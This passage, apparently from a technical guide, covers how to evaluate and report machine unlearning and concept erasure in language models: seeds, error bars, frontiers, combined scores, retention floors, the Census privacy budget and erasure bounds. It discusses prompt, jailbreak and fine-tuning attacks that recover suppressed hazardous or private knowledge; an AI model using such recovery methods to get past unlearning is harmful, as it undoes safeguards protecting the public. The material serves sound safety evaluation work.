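J = √[(σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning)]

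rounded up. If the two variances are equal and training costs 16 times as much as unlearning, the researcher should unlearn four times from each trained model. Several trained models are affordable in small experiments, since Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to train a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU. When the target comes from a large model's original training, nobody can repeat that training, and the error bars then apply only to that one model.

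Zehavi and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with five training seeds and kept the unlearning seed fixed, which suits this formula. Their search tested different values of α for each seed, so they couldn't average the points directly. Instead, they drew a curve through each seed's points, read off the capability at a common set of recovery levels, and averaged those readings. The resulting curve is clean but has error bars only for capability, because the recovery levels are fixed in advance. An engineer chooses α, however, and the same α may allow more recovery with one seed than with another. To show this variation, a researcher can run the search on one seed, reuse its α values for the others, and average the points at each value, which gives every point an error bar on both axes.

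Harsh settings may need more seeds than gentle ones. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), four runs with different seeds gave similar results for the first few unlearning steps and then diverged. The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%, and Lanyon and colleagues suggest alternatives such as the Wilson interval. If a model answers none of 40 forget-set questions correctly, the usual formula gives an error of zero, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 9%.

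### Attacking every point

The next table is an invented example in which two methods are each run at five strengths and tested against two attackers. One attacker uses prompts and the other fine-tunes the model. Capability is measured before any attack, as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Version | Capability kept | Recovery by prompts | Recovery after fine-tuning | On the frontier for prompts? | On the frontier for fine-tuning? |
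|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 99% | 70% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | 97% | 45% | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | 94% | 25% | 74% | Yes | No |
| A4 | 88% | 12% | 72% | Yes | No |
| A5 | 75% | 5% | 71% | Yes | No |
| B1 | 98% | 75% | 80% | No | Yes |
| B2 | 95% | 55% | 62% | No | Yes |
| B3 | 91% | 40% | 48% | No | Yes |
| B4 | 86% | 30% | 39% | No | Yes |
| B5 | 80% | 22% | 33% | No | Yes |

Against prompts, some version of A dominates each version of B. For instance, A3 retains three points more capability than B3, and its recovery is 15 points lower.

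When recovery is measured after fine-tuning, five of the seven points on the frontier come from B, and the other two are A's lowest-strength settings. Going from A3 to A5 lowers capability by 19 points but recovery by only three. When recovery is measured with prompts, the same change lowers it by 20 points, so someone who tested only prompts would think the loss of capability had brought a real gain in suppression.

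Researchers should therefore run the attacks on every version before choosing one. If a developer wants prompts to recover at most 25%, the most capable version that qualifies is A3, but fine-tuning recovers 74% from it. If the developer instead wants fine-tuning to recover at most 50%, no version of A qualifies, and the best choice is B3, which keeps 91% of the capability.

Singh and colleagues saw the same thing with real models. They ran their unlearning method, JensUn, for 200 steps and for 400. Before any attack, the two models answered 0% and 1% of the forgotten questions, so the shorter run looked at least as good. After further training on the retain set, the models answered 23% and 3%. The longer run was clearly better, and its model responded to ordinary instructions no worse.

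Attacking every point requires a moderate amount of extra computing time. In the WMDP experiments of Shkabrii and colleagues, unlearning a 7-billion-parameter model took 10 to 33 minutes on two graphics processors, and evaluating it took about ten. At the same speed, a 16-step fine-tuning attack and a second evaluation would add roughly 40–60% to the time for each point.

The researcher should look for dominated points only after this, and separately for each attacker. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that discarding a dominated setting loses none of the best trade-offs. But this holds only for the measures used to compare the settings. A researcher who discarded the dominated points after the prompt attack would have discarded all of Method B.

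The plot can show recovery on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, with one panel per attacker and marks for the original model and the retrained reference. Dominated points can stay on the plot in a faint color. Khan and colleagues also print their frontier as a list of numbers. The list includes the GRU model that their perplexity limit rules out, so readers can apply a different limit.

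The choice of recovery measure can change the results as much as the choice of attacker. Shkabrii and colleagues plotted the same runs on MUSE's news articles using two measures. When they measured recovery with questions about the articles, every method lost at least a third of the model's utility before it matched the retrained reference. When they measured word-for-word reproduction instead, PINT matched the reference and kept 91% of the utility.

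### Unequal tuning

A frontier shows the best results someone found for a method, which depend partly on how thoroughly they searched. Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve this. Chew and colleagues compared RMU and KL Min, each time using the same learning rate for both. RMU won easily at 10⁻⁵, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In another of their tests, a method that teaches the model to say it doesn't know had almost no effect at three of the four learning rates they tried.

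Each method therefore needs its own range of settings, but the search effort should be equal. Shkabrii and colleagues varied only the learning rate for gradient ascent but up to five settings for SimNPO, so the methods probably didn't get equally thorough searches. They did give every method nine runs on one benchmark, which tests whether unlearning can remove the traces of random noise planted in the training data. PINT had its largest lead there, keeping 91% of the model's utility against 63% for the best alternative, so extra runs can't explain that lead.

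Counting runs can mislead because a single run may test several models. Zehavi and colleagues allowed 25 tuning trials for SCALPEL and 20 for GradDiff and RMU, but each SCALPEL trial tested up to 14 values of α, and each trial of the other two tested every saved model. Papers should report the number of models evaluated as well as the number of trials. If one method already has more runs than another, the researcher can repeatedly draw the same number of runs at random from each and plot the average frontier.

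### Lucky runs

Even in a fair search, selecting the best result favors lucky measurements. Suppose every setting of a method truly allows 30% recovery, but each measurement varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest result will average 26.5% among five independent runs, 24.1% among 25 and 22.5% among 100. A method with 100 runs would appear four points better than an identical method with five. A frontier is especially prone to this bias because it consists entirely of best results.

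The remedy is to choose the points, freeze them and measure them again. New questions are enough to test how well unlearning worked on a particular model, because a model that came from a lucky run really is better. To show that the method works, researchers also need to rerun the chosen settings with new seeds.

Few papers do all of this. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) selects a saved model using only 15 responses, fixes that choice, and then evaluates the model on the full set of questions. The standard error on 15 responses can be as large as 13 points, so the choice may be poor, but the full evaluation gives a better estimate of the chosen model's performance. Zhu and colleagues scored every setting on a shortened version of MMLU, then ran the best three on the full exam and reported the average. They didn't repeat the test of hazardous knowledge, so luck may still inflate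 their forgetting scores.

After the new measurement, some of the chosen points may turn out to be dominated. The plot should still include them, because a user choosing from the original frontier could have picked one of them. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which studies the same problem in tuning ordinary machine-learning models, shows that removing them overstates the result.

Error bars show which differences are unlikely to be chance. If each recovery figure in the invented example came from 200 questions, the standard error for A2 after fine-tuning would be about 3 points. Its two-point advantage over B1 could then easily be chance, and B1, which keeps one point more capability, might actually dominate A2. The 26-point gap between A3 and B3 is far too large to be explained by chance.

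### Tuning on the test questions

Repeated measurement doesn't help if the same questions were used for tuning. *UnAct* (2026), which removes whole classes from a classifier, includes a rule for choosing a setting without a retrained reference. Among the settings that reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, the rule picks the one with the highest accuracy on the retained data. That accuracy is measured on the same test data used for the paper's reported results, so the chosen setting's score is probably slightly too high.

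Testing on the examples used for unlearning can make a method look better than it is. Chew and colleagues gave each method five training images of a person, landmark, car brand or fruit and tested it on ten others. In one of their examples, the model appeared to forget more and retain more on the training images than on the new ones. The gap was much larger for questions with images than for text alone, probably because the same landmark can look very different across photographs.

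They chose both the settings and the saved model using only the training images, so the test scores are fair. The choice may not be the best one, though, because a model that has merely memorized its training images can score well on them. Chew and colleagues recommend using a separate validation set, kept only for making these choices, when there are enough images.

Zehavi and colleagues kept most of their reported measures out of tuning, but the probability of the forgotten answers is both part of their tuning score and the recovery axis of their main chart.

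It is safest to use separate questions for unlearning, choosing settings and the final report. This is difficult when the target is one person with 20 known facts, because each stage would get only a handful. In that case, the researcher can reword the same questions differently for each stage. This tests whether the forgetting extends to new wording, but not whether it extends to facts outside the forget set.

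### Lines between points

Most charts join the points with straight lines, which can imply that models exist between the points when nobody has made them. In the invented example, the line from A3 to A4 on the prompt chart passes through 91% capability and 18.5% recovery. There may be no setting that gives this result, particularly if the model collapses somewhere between A3 and A4.

A service could achieve it on average by sending half of its questions to A3 and half to A4. But an attacker who asked the same question several times would soon get an answer from A3, the version that reveals more.

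Shkabrii and colleagues instead take the best capability that a method reached at each level of forgetting or beyond, which gives a staircase. A researcher who can accept at most 18.5% recovery by prompts would read off 88% capability, from A4, rather than 91%. If that difference matters, they can test a setting between the two.

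## Comparing methods and choosing an operating point

When two frontiers cross, neither method is better at every level of suppression. Many papers avoid the problem by combining their measures into one score and ranking methods by it. Dorna and colleagues ranked the same eight unlearned models by two such scores, and the model that came last in one ranking came first in the other.

### Two rankings of the same models

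Each model received three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The forgetting score combines four measures of remaining knowledge, including extraction strength and the truth ratio. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership-inference attacks match those for the retrained reference. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish. The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three scores (three divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so one very low score pulls the result down. The second ranking leaves out the privacy score.

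| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
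| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

With privacy, SimNPO comes first and GradDiff last. Without it, GradDiff comes first and SimNPO drops to sixth.

The paper reports 0.58 for the retrained reference in both rankings, but that figure is correct only for the first. In the second, the reference should score 0.47, the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99, as in the table above. Six of the eight models score higher than the reference they are supposed to imitate, because the forgetting score keeps rising after a model has forgotten more than the reference.

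Checking for dominance doesn't require averaging. On all three scores, SimNPO dominates UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and AltPO dominates IdkDPO, at least when scores are rounded to two decimal places. The other five models are on the frontier. On forgetting and utility alone, RMU also drops off the frontier, because NPO, AltPO and GradDiff all forget more and keep more utility. Yet RMU is second in the main ranking, 0.01 behind the winner.

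Most of the disagreement disappears if forgetting is measured by closeness to the reference. SimNPO's forgetting score is 0.01 away from the reference's, while GradDiff's is 0.66 away. SimNPO also has the highest privacy and utility scores, so by this standard it dominates all seven other models, whether or not privacy is included. Closeness is the better standard for TOFU, which imitates requests to delete personal data. For hazardous knowledge, where over-forgetting does less harm, a developer who could accept a utility of 0.79 might reasonably prefer GradDiff.

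Dorna and colleagues' tuning also affects the result. They chose each method's settings by the combined score without privacy, because measuring privacy requires a retrained reference model that a real developer wouldn't have. The GradDiff model in the table is therefore the one that scored best when over-forgetting wasn't penalized. A gentler version might have had much better privacy, so GradDiff's last place is weak evidence about the method itself.

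### The exchange rate inside a score

Any combined score implies a rate at which one measure can make up for another. Chew and colleagues rank methods by average performance on retained material minus average performance on the target, so a one-point drop on the target offsets a one-point drop on retained material.

With a harmonic mean, the relative weight of forgetting and utility depends on the model. If F is forgetting and U is utility, the mean is H = 2FU/(F + U). A small gain in F raises H by 2U²/(F + U)² times the gain, and a small gain in U raises it by 2F²/(F + U)² times the gain, so a point of forgetting is worth (U/F)² points of utility. That is about 9.8 points for the SimNPO model in the table and 0.66 for the GradDiff model. A developer who valued forgetting ten times as much as utility would probably still do so after switching to another model.

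Multiplying two penalties can also hide a failure on one of them, because the product is zero whenever either penalty is zero. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) multiplies a penalty for differing from the retrained reference on the forget set by the percentage of utility lost, so lower is better. The original model, with no unlearning, has lost no utility and gets a perfect 0.000, even though its forget-set penalty on the largest deletion task is 20.78 and a perfect match would get 0. The paper uses this product to choose each method's settings, which could favor settings that barely change the model.

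*Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a more cautious summary, which rewards forgetting only to the extent that it did not come from damage to the retain set. Its appendix also lists the forget and retain scores separately, so readers who would accept some damage can make their own comparison.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

Another approach is to hold one measure fixed and compare the other. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by weakening each unlearned model until it retains about as much as the others. They call the procedure "unlearning with control". It mixes the weights of the original and unlearned models:

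mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned one at α = 1. The experimenter picks a share τ of the original's performance on retained text that every model must keep, then finds the largest α that meets this threshold. Suppose τ is 0.9 and a harshly unlearned model keeps 60% of that performance at α = 1, 85% at 0.7 and 95% at 0.4. The largest acceptable α is then between 0.4 and 0.7, and a few more tests will find it. The experimenter then measures how much of the target knowledge remains in the mixed model at that α.

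The experimenter could also equalize retention by changing the learning rate or loss weights and unlearning again. Wang and colleagues tried this, but small changes in the settings had large effects, so they often missed their target retention even after extensive tuning. Mixing gave smoother control because performance generally fell steadily as α rose, and it required no new unlearning run.

They tested six methods on TOFU, using extraction strength to measure both the target and the retained text. The next table shows scores for four of the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, as percentages of the original model's scores. GA is plain gradient ascent, and KL adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

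| Method | Target left, 1% task | Retained, 1% task | Target left, 5% task | Retained, 5% task | Target left, 10% task | Retained, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 17% | 91% | 91% | 94% | 59% | 85% |
| NPO | 32% | 89% | 14% | 87% | 45% | 94% |
| GradDiff | 4% | 90% | 44% | 90% | 12% | 94% |
| KL | 6% | 89% | 12% | 87% | 34% | 94% |

When the task is to forget 1% of the data, GA beats NPO, with a lower extraction strength on the target (0.1333 against 0.2543). The order reverses when the task is to forget 5%, where GA scores 0.7033 and NPO 0.1104. A paper that ran only one of these tasks would have reported a clear winner. Either GradDiff or KL does best on each of the three tasks, although many later papers treat methods based on gradient ascent as weak baselines.

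Retention in the table ranges from 85% to 94%, so the methods aren't compared at equal retention. This doesn't affect the comparison between GA and NPO on the 1% and 10% tasks, where the method that forgot more also retained more. But on the 5% task GA retained seven points more than NPO, so a larger α for GA would have made the comparison fairer and might have removed much more of the target. The fairest comparison on that task is between NPO and KL, which retained exactly the same amount, and KL left slightly less of the target (0.0953 against 0.1104).

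GA's result on the 5% task looks even worse with reworded text. The mixed model's extraction strength on reworded forget-set answers was 0.4765, higher than the original model's 0.4126, so by that measure it had forgotten nothing.

Dorna and colleagues object that this procedure relies entirely on extraction strength. The measure did well in their tests, but it doesn't penalize over-forgetting or show whether the model still writes fluently when the target comes up. They concede that their benchmark has similar problems to a lesser degree. A researcher can fix much of this by using mixing only to equalize retention, then running the full set of recovery and capability measures on the mixed model.

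The mixed model also needs its own attack tests. Wang and colleagues attacked unlearned models with jailbreak prompts, further training and other methods to find out which measure kept its rankings after an attack, but a measure that is reliable across many models can still fail to detect a weakness in one of them. Mixing also moves the weights back toward a model that retains the target knowledge, so a little fine-tuning might recover more from the mixed model than from the unlearned one.

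A comparison at one value of τ covers only one point on each method's frontier. If two methods' frontiers cross, their ranking will reverse at some other value. Repeating the procedure at several values of τ takes little extra work, because the unlearning is already done, and it produces a frontier for each method rather than a single winner.

### Measuring the area under a frontier

A researcher can also reduce a whole frontier to one number by calculating the area under it. Suppose forgetting and capability both run from 0 to 1. Method C has a gentle setting with forgetting of 0.3 and capability of 0.98, and a harsh one with 0.9 and 0.60. Method D's two settings are closer together, at 0.6 and 0.90, and at 0.7 and 0.80. With a staircase rather than straight lines between the points, the areas are:

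C: 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.654

D: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.620

C has the larger area. But suppose that a model with a capability below 0.5 is useless, so that only capability above 0.5 should count. The areas become:

C: 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.204

D: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.270

Now D is ahead, although neither method has changed. The corner from which the area is measured is called the reference point. The general name for the area is hypervolume, which can also be computed for three or more measures.

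The area equals a method's average capability across all required levels of forgetting from 0 to 1, counting capability as zero at levels the method can't reach. Real developers don't weight all these levels equally. One who needs forgetting between 0.5 and 0.7 would get an average capability of 0.85 from D and 0.60 from C, regardless of which has the larger total area.

Shkabrii and colleagues rank methods by this kind of area on eight benchmarks, and PINT has the best trade-off on average. They cap the forgetting score, so over-forgetting doesn't increase the area. But their summary chart compares ranks, which don't show how much better one method is than another.

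The reference point matters for single models too. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) multiplies a forgetting score by a retention score, both corrected for guessing, which gives the area of the rectangle under one operating point. On the WMDP task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the original model and RMU both score 0.29, and the paper's own method scores 0.00.

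The original model gets credit for forgetting because the forgetting scale assigns zero to a model that answers every hazardous question correctly. Suppose the original model answers 60% of the hazardous questions and 65% of the general ones correctly. Its hazardous accuracy is 47% after correcting for guessing, so its forgetting score is 0.53 before any unlearning. Its retention score is also 0.53, and the product is 0.28. If the forgetting scale started from the original model's own accuracy, the original model would score zero.

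The 0.00 has a different cause. A forgetting score near zero is implausible after unlearning, because the model would have had to answer almost every hazardous question correctly. The retention score must therefore be near zero, which means that the model lost nearly all of its measured general knowledge. The same method scored best on the other three models in the study, so Atil and colleagues may have needed a gentler setting for this one.

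The scale of an axis can reverse a comparison as well. In the TOFU results of Khan and colleagues, GRU leaked less than GraphSU (38.13% against 46.83%) but had a much higher perplexity (79.11 against 3.27). If the reference point is 100% leakage and a perplexity of P, their areas are:

GRU: (100 − 38.13) × (P − 79.11)

GraphSU: (100 − 46.83) × (P − 3.27)

GraphSU's area is four times GRU's when P is 100, the two are equal when P is about 543, and GRU's is larger when P is 1,000. One natural choice for P is the size of the model's vocabulary, which is the perplexity of a model that guesses every word fragment at random. For GPT-2, the model in this experiment, that is 50,257, and GRU's area is then 16% larger. But perplexity is the exponential of an average loss, and if the axis shows the loss instead, GraphSU's area is 28% larger with the same reference point.

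Researchers who report an area should therefore publish the reference point and the scale of each axis, and check whether reasonable changes to either one alter the ranking. If the ranking changes, they should show the frontiers without a ranking.

### Setting a floor on retention

Many developers know roughly how much capability loss they could accept, even if they couldn't say how much loss a given gain in suppression is worth. They can rule out every model that exceeds their limit and pick the one with the lowest recovery among the rest. Statistical agencies usually do the reverse, fixing the risk and maximizing utility.

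In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared methods by the area under each one's frontier, counting only models above a retention floor. RULE uses reinforcement learning to make a model refuse questions about the target while answering similar questions about other subjects. They compared it with GA, NPO and SimNPO on RWKU, a benchmark that tests whether models forget real people, such as Stephen King. RULE had the largest area at every floor they tried between 0.4 and 0.7, while GA and SimNPO had zero area once the floor reached 0.6.

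The zeros are surprising because retention in the paper's main results is 79.8 out of 100 for GA and 76.5 for SimNPO, well above that floor. One possible explanation is that an area under a line needs at least two points, so a method with only one model above the floor would score zero, however good that model was.

Readers can use the main results to choose a model at each floor. The original model scored 76.9 on questions about the target and 87.6 on questions about related subjects. The table shows the published model with the lowest target score at each floor. PPO and Reinforce++ are two of the reinforcement learning algorithms that Zhang and colleagues tried with RULE.

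| Minimum retention score | Best model | Target score (lower is better) | Retention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 |
| 70 | RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 73.9 |
| 75 | SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| 78 | SimNPO with a retain loss | 47.0 | 79.5 |
| 80 | GA with a retain loss | 68.8 | 81.4 |

RULE is best up to a floor of 70, the highest that Zhang and colleagues used for their areas. At 75, SimNPO is best, even though its area was zero. The areas would therefore mislead someone who needed a score of at least 75 and had to choose from the published models. A RULE model saved earlier in training might have retained more, so this result isn't a fair judgment of the method itself. RULE's low target scores come largely from refusals, which may leave the knowledge in place for an attacker who gets past them.

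Since any floor is partly arbitrary, a report should give the range over which its conclusion holds, so that readers who would set a different floor can tell whether the result still applies. Khan and colleagues do this for their perplexity limit of 10. GraphSU has the lowest leakage of the methods they tested on TOFU with GPT-2 at every limit from 5 to 50. On the task where GRU leaked less, GRU would become the best choice only if the limit rose above 79.

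But a perplexity limit that suits one model may not suit another. When Khan and colleagues repeated this task with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, GraphSU's perplexity was 1.96 and no other method's was above 1.30, all well below 10. GraphSU leaked only 13.33%, compared with at least 90% for the others, so most developers would probably accept its higher perplexity. A limit of 1.5, however, would rule out GraphSU and leave only the methods that leaked far more. Expressing the limit as a change from the original model's perplexity would make it easier to compare across models.

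### How the Census Bureau chose its privacy budget

A frontier shows which trade-offs are possible, but not which one is right. Cox, Karr and Kinney raised this objection to the agencies' own maps. The US Census Bureau had to choose a trade-off in public when it used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census. The method has a privacy-loss budget, ε. A larger ε means less noise, which makes the counts more accurate but weakens the protection.

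In April 2021 the bureau published two test versions of the 2010 census counts, with ε set to 4.5 in one and 12.2 in the other, so that users could compare them with the counts it had published ten years earlier. That June, a committee of senior officials set the budget for the 2020 redistricting data at 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units.

Apart from a tiny probability of failure, the release can multiply an attacker's odds about any one person by at most e^ε. That factor is 90 for an ε of 4.5, about 200,000 for 12.2 and about 330 million for 19.61. These are upper limits for the worst imaginable attacker, and the actual risk may be far lower, but the limit at 19.61 rules out very little.

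The bureau had practical reasons to set the budget that high. States use the data to draw electoral districts, and courts use them to decide whether a map dilutes a minority's votes. For the April test data, the bureau aimed to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population accurate to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time in places with 500 or more people. It then raised the budget further after hearing from users.

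Most public objections concerned accuracy. Alabama, supported by 16 other states, sued in March 2021 to stop the bureau from using the method, but a panel of federal judges declined to block it. Civil-rights groups, including MALDEF and Asian Americans Advancing Justice, warned that the noise in the test data could make it harder to draw fair districts for minority voters. Steven Ruggles and other population researchers at the University of Minnesota argued that differential privacy went well beyond what the confidentiality law required and would damage research. The people whose answers the bureau was protecting had no comparable organization to speak for them, which may be one reason the budget moved in only one direction.

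### A social choice

The economists John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, and Ian Schmutte argue in a 2019 *American Economic Review* article that this kind of decision is a social choice. They write that computer science can supply the frontier, but the best point on it depends on how much people value privacy and accuracy.

Abowd and Schmutte treat accuracy and privacy as public goods. Everyone uses the same published statistics, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Everyone in the data also gets the same level of protection. The agency should therefore add up what all members of society would give up for slightly more accuracy, and compare the total with the privacy they would lose. The best point is where the two are equal. These values are hard to measure, and Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that good evidence on what people would pay for either one is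 scarce.

Among the published RWKU models, switching from SimNPO with a retain loss to RULE with PPO lowers retention by 5.6 points and the target score by 19.6, or 3.5 points of suppression gained for each point of retention lost. Switching from there to RULE with Reinforce++ lowers retention by another 9.7 points and the target score by only 4.8, or about half a point of suppression gained for each point of retention lost. Someone who thought a point of retention was worth two points of suppression would make only the first switch, while someone who valued it at four would keep the original model.

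The plain SimNPO model is the best one for a developer who needs a retention score of at least 75. But a developer who applied a fixed exchange rate between suppression and retention would never choose it, because at any rate at least one of the models on either side of it would score better. Bell and colleagues treated a limit and an exchange rate as two forms of the same choice. They usually are for smooth curves like those from added noise, but they may not be for a handful of unlearned models, so developers should decide which of the two they have in mind.

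### Who could set the limit for a model

When the target is one person's data, adding up everyone's preferences can leave that person unprotected. Millions of users might each lose a little capability if the developer removed the records thoroughly, and their combined losses could outweigh that person's interest in privacy. A right to erasure exists partly to protect individuals from that kind of sum, so a data protection regulator or a court is the natural body to set the limit on recovery, with the retrained reference as the standard. The developer can then choose the most capable model within that limit.

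For a former customer's files, the two companies can set the limit in their contract, since they know best how sensitive the files are and how much a weaker model would harm them. They could agree, for example, that a named set of attacks must recover no more than 2% above the reference's level. A single customer with little bargaining power might still need a legal minimum.

Instructions for making a pathogen mostly endanger people other than the developer and its customers, so a developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will probably accept too much recovery. A government body with the relevant expertise and access to secret tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is better placed to set the limit on recovery. It could base the limit on how much the model would help someone who already has textbooks, search engines and other models. This comparison can also justify a looser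 limit, because suppressing knowledge that is freely available elsewhere reduces capability and prevents little harm.

Users and developers have the stronger claim to set the floor on capability, since they are the ones who lose out when a model is weaker. A hospital that relies on a model for questions about infectious disease might need a much higher floor on virology than a company that uses it to write code. One model can't always satisfy both, and the developer may have to offer the hospital a separate version with stricter access controls.

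If no regulator or contract sets a limit, the developer will choose one itself. It might look at the frontier first and then announce a limit that its preferred model already meets. Stating the limit and the reasons for it before running the final tests makes this harder. The developer may still have good reasons to change its mind, as the Census Bureau did after seeing how much its early settings would distort the counts. It can then publish both limits and explain the change.

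## Reporting concept erasure

A report on concept erasure also needs a curve for each method and a separate result for each attacker, but researchers measure recovery differently. In the hiring example, the engineer erases gender from the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent résumés. The evaluator can't test a vector by asking it questions, so they train a classifier (a probe) to predict gender from the altered vectors. Recovery is how much better the probe predicts gender than a guess made without the vectors. Retained capability is how well a second classifier performs the intended task using the altered vectors.

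### Linear guardedness and LEACE

The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. Vectors linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best predictor that always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss, including the logistic loss that most probes minimize.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that vectors linearly guard a concept exactly when every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector. With a convex loss, spreading predictions around their average never reduces the average loss, so the predictor does no better on a group than always predicting that average. If the groups share an average vector, this constant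 prediction is the same for all of them, so the predictor does no better than one that ignores the vectors.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. It first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. In symbols,

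r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average vector, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P picks out the directions to remove. For a concept with two values there is only one such direction, out of perhaps 768. LEACE has no strength setting and so gives a single operating point. An evaluator who wants a curve can multiply the subtracted term by a factor between 0 and 1.

A small invented example shows what LEACE leaves behind. Half of a set of biographies describe nurses and half describe surgeons. Women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons. Each vector has two numbers, one for profession (1 for a nurse, 0 for a surgeon) and one for gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man). LEACE turns the gender number into a constant and subtracts 0.6 × (gender − 0.5) from the profession number:

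| Person | Share of biographies | Profession number before | Profession number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male surgeon | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |

Women and men now both average 0.5, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear probe can learn that 0.7 and −0.3 mean a woman while 1.3 and 0.3 mean a man, and it will then classify every example correctly.

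Even a single cutoff at 0.5 predicts gender correctly 80% of the time, because it separates nurses from surgeons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since accuracy at a cutoff is not a convex loss, but it means that "linearly guarded" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

### When the task itself reveals the concept

Now suppose the vectors hold only the profession. Call the profession Y and the gender Z, which agree 80% of the time if a nurse counts as agreeing with a woman. The engineer can hide gender only by hiding profession, for instance by flipping Y with probability p. A user who reads off the profession is then right with probability 1 − p. An attacker who guesses "woman" for every reported nurse is right when Y agrees with Z and wasn't flipped, or disagrees and was:

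0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p

| Flipping probability p | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Share of each advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The attacker does no better than chance only at p = 0.5, where the user does no better than chance either. The attacker's and the user's advantages over chance shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2p. A better method wouldn't help, because any information about profession in these vectors is also information about gender. LEACE would remove the only direction in which the vectors vary, leaving them all identical.

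### The limits of perfect erasure

The loss can be smaller when the vectors contain more. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information can survive if the altered vectors reveal nothing at all about the concept. Let X be the original vector, X′ the altered one and Z the concept. Perfect erasure means that the mutual information I(X′; Z), the number of bits that X′ reveals about Z, is zero. In that case

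I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The altered vector X′ can share no more information with the original vector X than X holds beyond the concept Z. Because X′ depends on Z only through X, I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z). The first term on the right is zero, and the second can't exceed H(X | Z).

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the eraser receives only the vector, that no vector occurs in more than one concept group, and that the possible vectors and concept values are finite in number, with more vectors than concept values. Under these assumptions, perfect erasure can always keep some information. An eraser reaches the bound if X′ and Z together determine X. Chowdhury and colleagues construct such an eraser for data in which the groups' distributions differ only in the order of their probabilities.

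The two-number vectors for nurses and surgeons meet all these conditions. Women are nurses with probability 0.8 and surgeons with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are reversed for men. The bound is 0.72 bits, and the eraser that reaches it gives one output for female nurses and male surgeons and another for male nurses and female surgeons. The output records only whether people work in the more common profession for their gender, and it carries no information about gender or profession.

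A different eraser can do better at the task. It relabels three-eighths of the female nurses as surgeons and three-eighths of the male surgeons as nurses, and leaves everyone else unchanged. Half of each gender then appears as a nurse, so gender is perfectly hidden, and the reported profession is right 70% of the time. No perfect eraser can exceed 70% here, because it has to close a 60-point gap between women and men. Yet this eraser keeps only 0.24 bits of information about the original vector. That information measures general utility, and a report that gave only that figure would make the useless eraser look better.

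The profession-only vectors break two of the assumptions, because both genders share the same vectors and there are only two possible vectors for two genders. The bound is still 0.72 bits, but the flipping example showed that no information can survive erasure.

In tests with artificial data, Chowdhury and colleagues' eraser hid the concept completely. It retained as much information as the bound allows when the distributions matched, and less when they didn't. LEACE leaked much more of the concept, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased it well but lost much of the information. On real text vectors, Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

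### Obliviator's trade-off curves

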